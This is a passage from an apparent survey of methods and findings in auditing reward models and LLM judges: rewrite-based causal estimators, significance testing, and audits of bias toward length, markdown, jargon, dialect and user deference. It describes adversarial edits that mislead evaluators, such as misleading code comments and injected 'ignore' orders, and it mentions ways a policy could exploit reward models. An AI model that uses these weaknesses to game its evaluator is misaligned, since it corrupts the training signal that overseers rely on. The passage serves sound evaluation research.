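Reber and colleagues tested all three estimators on a version of the vowel example where the right answer was already known, using film reviews and a reward model called FsfairX. As they raised the share of misspelled words in the reviews that start with a vowel, the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. Some of their ArmoRM examples follow the same pattern. Two misspelled reviews gained about 0.03 from the first rewrite, which corrected their spelling, and their scores changed by only about 0.001 in the second.

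For a second test, they treated a sentiment classifier as a reward model. It scores texts higher for being positive, so length should have little effect. They drew eleven sets of about 9,150 reviews each from a collection of film reviews. In the first set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long. In the last, all of the positive reviews were long and all of the negative ones were short. The naive estimate inevitably changed a lot from set to set, because in the last set the long reviews were also the positive ones, which the classifier is supposed to score higher. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate barely changed.

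They repeated this with 5,148 replies from HelpSteer, a dataset that people have rated for helpfulness and complexity, selecting replies so that the two ratings were increasingly correlated. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score, but it should not depend on which replies the tester selects. The naive estimate rose as the correlation grew stronger, while both rewrite estimates stayed nearly constant. The double-rewrite estimate changed the least.

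A constant estimate can still be wrong. The 40 extra words would cause the same error of 0.4 in each of these sets, so this design would never reveal it. The tests with vowels and the sentiment classifier are more convincing because the true effect is close to zero in both. But changing the first letter of a review is much easier than making a reply helpful, so good results there don't guarantee good results on harder attributes.

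Reber and colleagues then compared the naive estimate and RATE on several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. The company NCSOFT designed one of the models to correct several biases in FsfairX, including a preference for length. According to RATE, the correction achieved less than the naive estimates suggest, and it may have led the model to penalise complexity.

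The authors suggest that much of the reported preference for length may come from naive evaluation. Their printed examples suggest another possible reason for the low estimate. Averaged over the eight examples from ELI5, a forum where people ask for simple explanations, the estimated effect of length is 0.019 points with the single rewrite and 0.002 with the double rewrite. One short answer began "Pros for ssd's" and scored 0.134. The longer version, which also corrected "ssd's" to "SSDs", scored 0.174, and the version shortened again scored 0.163. Most of the gain remained after the extra length was removed, as we would expect if tidying had caused it.

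The four answers that started out long are harder to explain this way. Shortening lowered all four scores, by 0.009 on average, but lengthening them again brought no average gain. Shortening may have removed details that GPT-4o could not recover, and the words it added instead did not raise ArmoRM's average score. If so, RATE measured the effect of the length a rewriter adds, which is mostly padding. That is the right effect to measure if the concern is that a policy will learn to pad its answers, but it doesn't show how length that comes with detail affects the score. Four answers are too few to confirm this explanation, but anyone with the full set of rewrites could check it by comparing the facts in the original long answers with those in the lengthened ones.

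### Other ways to handle imperfect edits

A second rewrite is not always possible. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), a paper from another field, instead compares the effect of the intended edit with that of a harmless paraphrase. In a test of the language model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, changing the patient's gender changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1%. On its own, the 14.9% would look like bias, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

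Larger edits tend to cause larger changes, so the main tests compared each targeted edit with a language model's paraphrase that changed about the same fraction of the text's tokens. When this comparison was applied to an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can still detect a real effect, and it showed clear gender bias when a model had to guess people's occupations from their biographies.

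The rates of changed answers ignore direction, while RATE averages gains and losses, which can cancel out. If changing the gender turned 7% of answers from yes to no and another 7% from no to yes, the average treatment effect would be zero because the model favours neither gender, but 14% of its answers would still have changed. Testers need the signed average to know whether training would push a policy towards an attribute. To know whether individual scores are reliable, they also need the rate of changed answers.

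Yang and colleagues also raise a difficulty that affects every method here. Each edit expresses the attribute in particular words, so "the effect of gender" has no single value until someone specifies the wording. One remedy is to vary the wording and see whether the effect holds. For RATE, that means repeating the test with differently phrased instructions and preferably a different rewriter.

A statistical adjustment can replace the second rewrite. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) produce edited texts by altering a language model's internal activations. These edits also change other features, so the researchers use the text's embedding to control for them. But a good embedding also encodes whether the text has the target attribute, so controlling for the full embedding leaves no comparable texts with and without the attribute,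 and the effect can't be estimated. The researchers therefore remove the part of the embedding that the attribute's measured strength can predict and control for the rest. In simulations with known effects, this gave much better estimates than controlling for the full embedding.

This adjustment works best for off-target changes that vary from one text to another. If every helpful version is exactly 40 words longer, the attribute predicts the extra length perfectly. The procedure then removes length from the embedding along with helpfulness, so the error of 0.4 would remain.

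When no correction is trustworthy, the tester can still ask how large the remaining error would have to be to change the conclusion. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) does this for a related problem, testing whether a language model does better on published test questions because it has seen them before. Opoku and Banahene compare the model's accuracy on each question with its accuracy on rewritten versions. Since a rewrite can make a question harder, they also rewrite questions that were never published, to measure how much rewriting alone changes accuracy. They then allow this change to differ between the published and unpublished questions by up to $\rho$.

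The same reasoning works for an evaluator. Suppose the measured effect of an attribute lies between $L$ and $U$, and the effect of a placebo rewrite lies between $L_C$ and $U_C$. If the rewriting error in the real test differs from the placebo's by at most $\rho$, the attribute's own effect lies in the interval

$$\big[\,L - U_C - \rho,\;\; U - L_C + \rho\,\big].$$

If the measured effect is between 0.10 and 0.40 and the placebo effect is between −0.05 and 0.05, the interval is 0.05 to 0.45 when $\rho=0$. Its lower end reaches zero when $\rho$ is 0.05, so we can conclude that the evaluator rewards the attribute only if the two errors differ by less than 0.05. Opoku and Banahene report results for a range of $\rho$ values that they fixed before seeing the data, which prevents a tester from choosing a convenient value afterwards.

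Their results also show a limit of comparing two versions of a text. They deliberately trained four models on the published wording of some questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on that wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing the two wordings therefore shows only 6 of the 25 points. RATE likewise cannot detect anything that affects both rewritten texts equally. If an evaluator gave a large bonus to GPT-4o's prose, both texts would receive it and the estimate would not change.

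### How many pairs to use

An estimate from a sample needs a margin of error. If the differences $\delta_i$ have standard deviation $s$ and there are $n$ of them, the 95% margin is about

$$\pm\,1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}.$$

With a standard deviation of 1.5 and 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error is $1.96 \times 1.5/20 \approx 0.15$. An estimated effect of 0.2 would then be distinguishable from zero, but its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.05 to 0.35. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 would take about 3,460 pairs, because cutting it to about a third takes about nine times as many.

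The ATT and ATU each use only part of the sample. If 100 of the 400 answers have the attribute, the margin for the ATT is about 0.29. It therefore makes sense to choose a sample with enough answers to estimate the quantity of interest.

Pairing greatly reduces the number of answers required. Scores usually vary much more between answers than between two versions of one answer. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3.0 overall, and the scores of paired versions have a correlation of 0.875. The standard deviation of the differences is then

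$$\sqrt{2 \times 3.0^2 \times (1-0.875)} = 1.5.$$

To match the precision of 400 pairs, the naive estimator would need 3,200 answers in each group, and it would still have its bias.

Several rewrites of one answer do not count as independent pairs. If a tester rewrites each of 80 answers five times, they should first average the five differences for each answer, and $n$ is 80. The extra rewrites reduce the noise from the rewriter but provide no information about how the effect varies across answers.

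The cost of rewriting is rarely the constraint. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or roughly a quarter of a cent per review. At that rate, 400 reviews cost about $1 and 3,460 cost about $8. Having people check the rewrites costs far more, but it may be the better use of money, since a larger sample reduces only the sampling error and not the systematic error from judge noise and flawed edits. Shin and Sala prove a bound for their own use of paired scores that adds these two errors and divides the total by the size of the real effect.

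### Testing many attributes at once

An audit usually covers more than one attribute. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 reward models on ten kinds of edit, for a total of 260 tests in each subject area. If no edit had any effect, running each test at the 5% level would still produce about 13 false alarms per subject area.

They start from pairs of answers in RM-Bench, one better and one worse. For each pair, they calculate the reward model's confidence in the better answer, $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, before and after the edit. The drop in confidence for pair $i$ is $\Delta_i$. From the mean and standard deviation of these drops over $N$ pairs, they calculate an effect size and a test statistic:

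$$\hat e = \frac{\bar\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)}, \qquad \hat t = \frac{\bar\Delta}{\text{sd}(\Delta)/\sqrt N} = \hat e\,\sqrt N.$$

To judge whether $\hat t$ is larger than chance would produce, they use a permutation test. If the edit has no systematic effect, each $\Delta_i$ is as likely to be positive as negative. A program therefore flips the sign of each one at random, recalculates the statistic and repeats this $B$ times. If $c$ of the results are at least as large as the real one, then

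$$\hat p = \frac{c+1}{B+1}.$$

If 12 of 999 repetitions match or exceed the real statistic, $\hat p = (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013$. Adding 1 to both counts prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of repetitions could justify. The test does not require the differences to be normally distributed, and Zang and colleagues found that they often are not. It also works for the differences that RATE produces.

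With 400 pairs, an effect size of just over 0.08 is significant in this one-sided test, so a significant result may be too small to matter. Zang and colleagues therefore count a reward model as vulnerable only if the p-value is low and the effect size is above a margin set in advance. But their effect size depends on how consistent a change is as well as how large it is. If confidence fell by almost exactly 0.01 on every pair, the standard deviation would be tiny and the effect size very large. It is better to report the average change in score points as well, since that is what affects a policy in training.

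When there are many tests, false alarms can be limited by controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the effects reported. The standard method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $\alpha k/L$, and reports the first $k$ effects. For example, ten tests might give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, with the other five above 0.2. For $\alpha=0.05$, the first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure reports four effects. Judging every test at 5% would report five. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests, would report two.

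Zang and colleagues modify this procedure because they expect real effects to be more common in some groups of edits than in others. Half of their edits add noise to the prompt, such as typos or a stray web link, and half restyle the answers. They estimate the probability $\hat w_i$ that edit $i$ has no effect and raise its limit to $\alpha k/(L\hat w_i)$. In the example, if $\hat w$ is 0.5 for the fifth test and 1 for the others, the fifth limit becomes 0.05 and that effect is reported too. They prove an upper bound on the false discovery rate, but it contains extra terms that become small only when there are many tests. With ten tests, those terms are too large for the bound to guarantee much, so the ordinary procedure is safer for a small audit.

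On RM-Bench's chat questions, replacing words with synonyms significantly reduced confidence in the better answer for 20 of the 26 reward models. Translating the answers did so for 22, and lengthening them for only four. Zang and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on surface wording more than on meaning.

Reward Auditor's examples of the edits make this less certain. In the example of a lengthened answer, the original says that the twenty-third day of a month is a Tuesday, and the longer version says Wednesday. In the synonym example, the original calls a Danish pork dish "roast beef", and the rewrite corrects the mistake. RM-Bench plants factual errors in the worse chat answers, so a rewriter that corrects such an error removes the reason for preferring the other answer. A good reward model should then become less confident. Reward Auditor compares originals with single rewrites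 and doesn't correct for off-target changes, so its p-values show that confidence fell but not that style was the cause. Because it edits both answers in a pair, it also misses any bonus that a reward model gives equally to both. Running the same permutation test on RATE's double rewrites, one answer at a time, would address both problems.

Zang and colleagues found signs that their measure predicts what happens in training. They chose five reward models with low vulnerability and five with high, and trained two policies against each, one on ordinary data and one on data that included the edits. GPT-4o then compared the two policies' answers. The more vulnerable the reward model, the less often the policy trained with the edits won, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in the reward models' accuracy after the edits predicted this win rate much less well, with a correlation of −0.26.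 Choosing only models with low or high vulnerability tends to inflate a correlation, so ten models picked at random would probably show a weaker link.

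## What audits of reward models found

RATE measures an effect in score points. Most other audits count choices, such as how often a reward model picks the better of two answers before and after an edit, or how often it picks the version with more of some feature. Counts make it easy to compare reward models with different score scales, but they don't show how much each score changed.

### Harmless and misleading edits

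Wu and colleagues published reWordBench in March 2025. They built it from RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. Leading reward models ranked at least 95% of those pairs correctly, but Wu and colleagues suspected that some had learned patterns specific to the test. They selected ten models from the December 2024 leaderboard. Seven were classifiers, which score each answer, and three were generative, which read both answers and name the better one. The researchers then applied their 28 transformations and measured accuracy again.

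Eighteen of the transformations, including typos and paraphrases, should leave an informed reader's choice unchanged. Four are deliberately misleading. Two encode the question in a simple cipher, which mostly tests whether a model can decode it, and four are jailbreak prompts, which test safety. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after nine of the transformations for two classifiers and one generative model (Skywork-Critic).

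| Edit | Kind | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the text | Harmless | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 95 → 95 |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | Harmless | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | Harmless | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters | Harmless | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
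| Formats of the two maths answers swapped | Harmless | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
| "# bad" after each line of both programs | Harmless | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 99 → 99 |
| "# bad" in the right program, "# good" in the wrong one | Misleading | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |
| Each program followed by the other | Misleading | 93 → 15 | 96 → 39 | 99 → 49 |
| Right answer quoted before the question, with an order to ignore it | Misleading | 91 → 82 | 92 → 83 | 95 → 81 |

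Two of the edits add comments to programs. When the comments praise the wrong program, two of the three models choose it more than half the time. Accuracy hardly changes when both programs carry the comment "# bad", so the errors come from what the comments claim about the code, not from clutter.

A different kind of test adds each program to the end of the other, after a return statement. The added lines never run, but both answers now contain the same code in a different order. A model has to work out which part runs, so a failure may reflect weak reasoning about code more than sensitivity to presentation.

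Swapping the maths formats gave the clearest evidence of a learned shortcut. When the box was moved to the wrong solution, the Skywork classifier lost 22 points. InternLM2 lost none, so a reward model can avoid this fault.

The other harmless edits are harder to interpret. Look-alike letters appear the same to readers, but the reward model receives unfamiliar characters, and its accuracy falls towards the 50% of random guessing. Language models rarely write such characters, so this matters mainly if someone might plant them. Paraphrasing may lower accuracy partly because it narrows the real gap in quality between the answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) explains that in some RewardBench pairs, one answer counts as better because a stronger model wrote it. If Llama-3-70B rewrites both answers in its own words, it may improve the weaker one. Paraphrases, typos and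 look-alike letters also alter the question, so a reward model may fail because it misreads what the user asked.

An edit can also raise accuracy, which is still a sign of weakness because a robust model's accuracy would not change. QRM-Llama3.1-8B, another of the classifiers, ranked 71% of pairs correctly, but 83% after Wu and colleagues added strings such as "and true is true" to the text. Adding "# bad" to both programs in a pair raised its accuracy on code from 70% to 91%. Some edits that barely affected accuracy still changed the scores drastically, which could destabilise a policy in training.

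The classifier with the highest accuracy before editing lost first place after 18 of the 28 edits. That count includes the misleading edits and the jailbreaks. Three of the seven classifiers started at 92% and a fourth at 91%, so a small change could reorder them. Newer models have since overtaken all seven. For example, the Skywork-Reward-V2 family of 2025 supersedes both Skywork classifiers in the audit.

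### Comparing reward models with people

A reward model can pass every ranking test and still give a feature far more weight than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models for this in 2025, all trained on the earlier Skywork data. Three of the four were also in reWordBench. For each of five features, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrote that version to have less. They compared the two rewrites, as RATE does.

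Averaged over the five features, miscalibration, or how often the reward models disagreed with most people, was 39.4%. The models' skew towards the longer version, or how often they picked it, was 60.1%, compared with 33.7% for people. For jargon, the models' skew was 47.5% and people's was 20.9%. By the standard of invariance, 47.5% looks almost perfect because it is close to half. It counts as a fault only because people dislike needless jargon and the models' choices did not reflect that. The models' choices also did not track which uses of jargon people minded. They disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon pairs, while two judges choosing independently at those two rates would disagree on about 49%.

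The models did much better with lists. They picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people picked it about as often. With flattery, the models' skew was close to the human one, but they still disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs.

The result for vagueness needs more caution than the others. Crowdworkers judged the other four features, but the vagueness questions were about research on language processing, so three of the researchers, who knew what the study was testing, judged those pairs themselves. In the published example, the specific answer is continuous prose and the vague one is a series of labelled points. The same models strongly prefer structured text, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for that layout. Double rewriting can't remove this error if making an answer vague adds the labels and making it specific removes them.

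Anyone repeating the test should also write a new instruction for removing structure, because the one in the paper's appendix is a copy of the instruction for removing flattery. The copy is probably a printing mistake, since people and models are unlikely to have agreed so strongly if both versions had been lists.

#### Tracing the preferences to training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for these features in 2,500 pairs from the models' training data. An answer with a list usually beat one without, as described earlier, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's. They describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' choices than of people's. The opposite signs seem more important than the ratio, because they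 mean the models tended to reward features that people tended to mark down.

The models could have learned to favour lists and jargon from their training data, where both were more common in the winning answers. The preference for length is harder to explain. People usually rejected the longer version in the test, and the correlation between length and human choices was about the same in the training sample, so a model that copied that pattern would not prefer long answers. The study compares only correlations. Retraining the models on data without the imbalance would test the explanation directly.

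#### The fine-tuning remedy

To correct the models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer. The labels stayed the same, and no new human judgments were needed because the losing answer was already worse. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, added 250 ordinary pairs for lists and for jargon, and trained the reward models further on these pairs.

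Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The table shows the change for each feature in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
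| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The models chose the longer version less often, but there is little evidence that they got better at predicting when people prefer it. For lists and flattery, agreement may even have fallen. In every new pair, the losing answer has the feature, which trains a model to score the feature lower whether or not it was overvalued before. The models' skew for lists already matched people's, and their skew for flattery was already a little low, so the training pushed both too low.

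Training on length, jargon and vagueness together worked about as well as training on each alone, and lowered the RewardBench score by about 0.9%. But GPT-4o wrote both the test pairs and the training pairs from the same instructions. The models may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's way of adding jargon, so a test with a different rewriter would be more convincing.

### Dialect

In February 2025, Mire and colleagues compared how 17 reward models treat White Mainstream English (often called Standard American English) and African American Language (AAL), a variety with its own grammar and sound patterns. They took 1,843 items from RewardBench, leaving out code, and translated the question and both answers into AAL. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

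Mire and colleagues translated the texts using two existing sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. The developers of both sets had checked them with speakers of AAL. For the grammar rules, three speakers judged more than 2,500 sentence pairs, and a majority found each rule's results acceptable at least 91.4% of the time. Linguistics students who speak AAL rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. These checks used other texts, and Mire and colleagues made only a limited check of their own translations.

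All 17 reward models ranked the African American Language (AAL) pairs less accurately than the mainstream English pairs, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model preferred the answer that refused to help when a question about an iPhone was in mainstream English, but preferred the answer that gave out a PIN when the question was in AAL.

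The researchers also compared the scores each model gave to the same answers in mainstream English and African American Language (AAL). Every model scored the mainstream versions higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But when they repeated the comparison with 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, mostly tweets, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL, and two showed no significant preference.

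The subject matter may account for some of this difference, since tweets don't look much like a chatbot's answers and the models had to score them without a question. The direction of the rewriting may also contribute. The AAL text is the rewrite in the RewardBench pairs, but in most of the pairs written by people it is the original tweet, and the mainstream English version is the rewrite. A reward model that gave slightly unnatural text lower scores would tend to score the original higher in both cases.

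Misspelling could explain some of the lost accuracy. InternLM2-20B-Reward, which was also in reWordBench, lost 4 points on the AAL pairs and about 7 when Wu and colleagues added keyboard typos. The two tests used different parts of RewardBench, so the comparison is rough. A control with the same number of spelling and grammar changes, but none that belong to a dialect, would help test this explanation. The evaluator is less accurate for AAL speakers whatever the cause, but which fix would work depends on the cause.

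Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor replies in the user's dialect. For questions in AAL, every model scored a mainstream answer above an AAL one, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. For mainstream questions the range was 0.39 to 0.96, so the dialect of the question made little difference. AAL speakers should decide whether it ought to matter. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

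All 17 models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models score higher than these on general benchmarks, but that alone doesn't mean they treat dialects more equally.

### Why the audits disagree about length

Reber and colleagues found a much smaller effect of length than a naive comparison shows, while Bharadwaj and colleagues count length among the clear biases of reward models. The estimator can't explain this difference, because both groups used double rewriting. Both also used GPT-4o as the rewriter, with almost the same instruction to make the answer longer and change nothing else.

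The studies differ most in their standard of comparison. These models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 50% for a model with no preference. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the result is barely distinguishable from no preference. If the score differences were roughly normal, it would correspond to an average gain of about a quarter of their standard deviation, which is reasonably consistent with a small effect. The bias looks large because people picked the longer version only a third of the time. Reber and colleagues compared their estimate with a larger, naive estimate, so length bias looked small.

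People disliked the longer versions, which also supports the suggestion that GPT-4o added mostly padding. If so, both studies suggest that reward models slightly reward padding when they should penalize it.

The choice of model matters as well. Fein and colleagues found that the direction of the bias had reversed in several newer models.

| Audit | Reward models | Longer version | Comparison | Result |
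|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | From 2024 | GPT-4o's lengthening of forum answers and film reviews | Average score difference after double rewriting | Much smaller than the naive estimate |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Four, trained on the earlier Skywork data | GPT-4o's lengthening of its own answers | How often the model picks the longer version after double rewriting | 60.1%, against 33.7% for people |
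| Fein and colleagues | One older and four newer | A wordier correct maths solution by Llama-3.1-8B | How often each correct version beats a wrong solution | The older model favours the wordier version; several newer ones mark it down |

The naive comparison between score and length can mislead. In the audit by Fein and colleagues, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B gave lower scores to the wordier maths solutions, even though its scores had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. These results can both be true if better answers in RewardBench 2 tend to be longer, or if the model treats length differently in maths. For the older DeBERTa model, the correlation was 0.61, and the controlled test also found that longer answers scored higher.

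Comparing several answers to the same prompt removes some of the confounding without any rewriting. Fein and colleagues did this with 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. Within a prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. A claim about length bias therefore needs to specify the model, what the extra words contain, and whether the answers compared are to one prompt or many.

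### Other findings from 2026

That audit, which Fein and colleagues published in March 2026, examined more than length. Of the five models it covered, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, and three others were close to the top.

One audit tested for deference to the user by taking only questions that a reward model had answered correctly and adding an answer suggested by the user. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. When the user suggested the right answer, agreement ranged from 60% to over 99%, although it should have been 100% because the models had already chosen that answer without the suggestion.

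The DeBERTa model agreed with right suggestions 60% of the time and with wrong ones 63% of the time. Deference can't explain the cases where it abandoned a right answer after the user endorsed it. Some of its errors probably come from the mere presence of an extra sentence, and a test with a neutral remark of similar length would show how many. AllenAI's model is a better example of deference, because it agreed with right suggestions 99.6% of the time and with wrong ones 58% of the time.

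Fein and colleagues also moved the correct option among positions A to D in multiple-choice questions. This should not affect the score, but every model favoured some positions, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

They also measured how typical each answer was of each of ten open language models, compared with the others in the group, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. A rewrite made with a language model may therefore gain or lose points because of which model wrote it. The method requires a language model's internal probabilities, so they could not test GPT-4o, which wrote the pairs for many of these audits.

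*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, February 2026) used a language model to propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. It found that Skywork-V2-8B often wrongly favours answers with redundant spacing and answers with made-up content. reWordBench would probably have missed the spacing bias. One of its edits puts spaces around punctuation and lowered no model's accuracy by more than about 2 points, but it added the spaces to both answers, so any bonus for spacing would have cancelled out.

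Some audits from 2026 still use old models. *RewardExplainer* (September 2026) describes six possible ways to exploit the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, found by examining 50 pairs of answers. That model was also among the 17 in the earlier dialect audit.

Other researchers use existing pairs of answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a benchmark of 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers in which the longer answer is at least 1.3 times the length of the other, has at least as much markdown, and lost the human vote. Real pairs avoid the artificial wording of rewrites, but the two answers can differ in ways besides length and markdown. A scorer that always chose the shorter answer would get every pair right, so the benchmark needs a matching set in which people preferred the longer one.

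Changing one word in a sentence can require changing another, which makes the comparison less clean. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (May 2026), an audit of social bias, compares sentences meant to differ only in a pronoun. In 34 of 240 pairs, changing "she" to the singular "they" also changed "was" to "were". ArmoRM scored the "they" version higher in 71% of those pairs, a larger share than in the rest, so the verb change may explain part of its apparent gender preference.

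## What audits of LLM judges found, and correcting scores without retraining

Unlike a typical reward model, an LLM judge can explain its verdicts, but formatting can still sway it. In April 2026, *Judging the Judges* reported a test of five judges on answers to 50 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced each answer in markdown and in plain prose with the same content. Every judge compared the two versions in both orders and could call a tie. The style-bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for plain prose, so a judge with no preference scores 0 and one that always picks markdown scores 1.

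The table also gives a similar score for preferring the longer of two answers, and the choices that judges and people made on 30 of the markdown pairs.

| Judge | Style bias | Preference for longer answers | Chose markdown (30 pairs) | Chose plain (30 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 | 83% | 17% |
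| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | | | 57% | 43% |

Style was the largest bias for every judge except Llama, which had a slightly stronger preference for length. The style bias varied widely by subject. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude picked markdown every time, but on creative writing their scores fell to 0.25 and 0. GPT-4o preferred plain prose for creative writing, with a score of −0.45. The tests ran between April and June 2025, and newer models have since replaced all five judges, so the figures are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how a current judge behaves.

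Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04 in a test that used two identical answers, which a judge can call a tie. Order mattered more when the answers differed. On 400 pairs of real answers, GPT-4o called a tie 4% of the time. When the experimenter ran each comparison in both orders and recorded any disagreement as a tie, the share rose to 21%. About a sixth of the verdicts changed between the two runs, though noise may explain some of the changes.

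### How much two annotators can show

The human figure comes from 60 verdicts by two annotators, one of them the study's author. The margin of error given earlier, about 44% to 70%, doesn't account for differences between annotators. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, but two people are too few to show how much a larger group would vary.

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown in 29 of the 30 pairs and Flash in 27, well outside this range. Llama chose markdown in 22 of the 23 pairs where it chose a winner. Its overall rate of 73% is much closer to the range only because it called the other seven pairs ties, while the people called none. GPT-4o chose markdown in 16 of 28 pairs, or 57%, the same rate as the people.

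The sample is therefore enough to show that four of the judges preferred markdown much more consistently than these two readers did. It isn't enough to decide how much a feature should be allowed to affect the score. It also can't show which version of a given answer was better, because the annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs and would have agreed on 50% by chance, given how often each preferred markdown. The study doesn't break down the human verdicts by subject, so it can't rule out that readers also prefer markdown for maths, where the judges' preference was strongest.

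### A benchmark of twelve biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 11 LLM judges and seven reward models on 12 kinds of bias. They started with pairs of answers that people had ranked, then changed the presentation to favor the worse answer. For seven features of style, including length, formatting, citations and confidence, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to weaken the feature in the better answer and add it to the worse one. In other tests, they left the text of both answers unchanged but told the judge that most people preferred the worse one, inserted "wait, wait, wait" and a promise to think again between the two so that the second looked like a correction of the first, or swapped their order. In the remaining tests, they began the better answer with a statement of its author's gender or race.

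Their main measure, the bias sensitivity rate, takes the pairs that an evaluator ranked correctly before the edit and reports the share it got wrong afterwards:

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{\text{right before and wrong after}}{\text{right before}}.$$

| Evaluator | Accuracy before | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 |
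| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0, trained to judge | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 83.1% | 23.3% | 588 | 161 |

The last two rows show reward models. They ranked the original pairs about equally well, but one was twice as sensitive to the edits, so accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of robustness. Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, did worse than general models prompted to judge.

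A low BSR is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because an unbiased but noisy judge would also get some pairs wrong the second time. Claude lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, a net loss of 93 out of 4,504 pairs, or about two percentage points of accuracy. For the Skywork model, losses and gains were close enough that chance could explain the difference (p = 0.056). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they differed by a factor of nine. The totals can also hide a particular weakness, as the Skywork model's BSR was 3.6% for citations but 20.4% for formatting.

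Zhou and colleagues' check on their rewrites may make judges look better than they are. Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the pairs with style and identity edits, and the researchers kept only those in which it still preferred the better answer. This removes pairs in which the edit changed which answer was actually better, but also pairs in which the edit caused Gemini to choose the wrong answer and would probably have done the same to similar judges.

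Order had a larger effect here than in the test with identical answers. Moving the better answer from first to second place reversed 9.6% of Claude's correct verdicts, 25.4% of Kimi K2's and 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's.

#### Training against the biases

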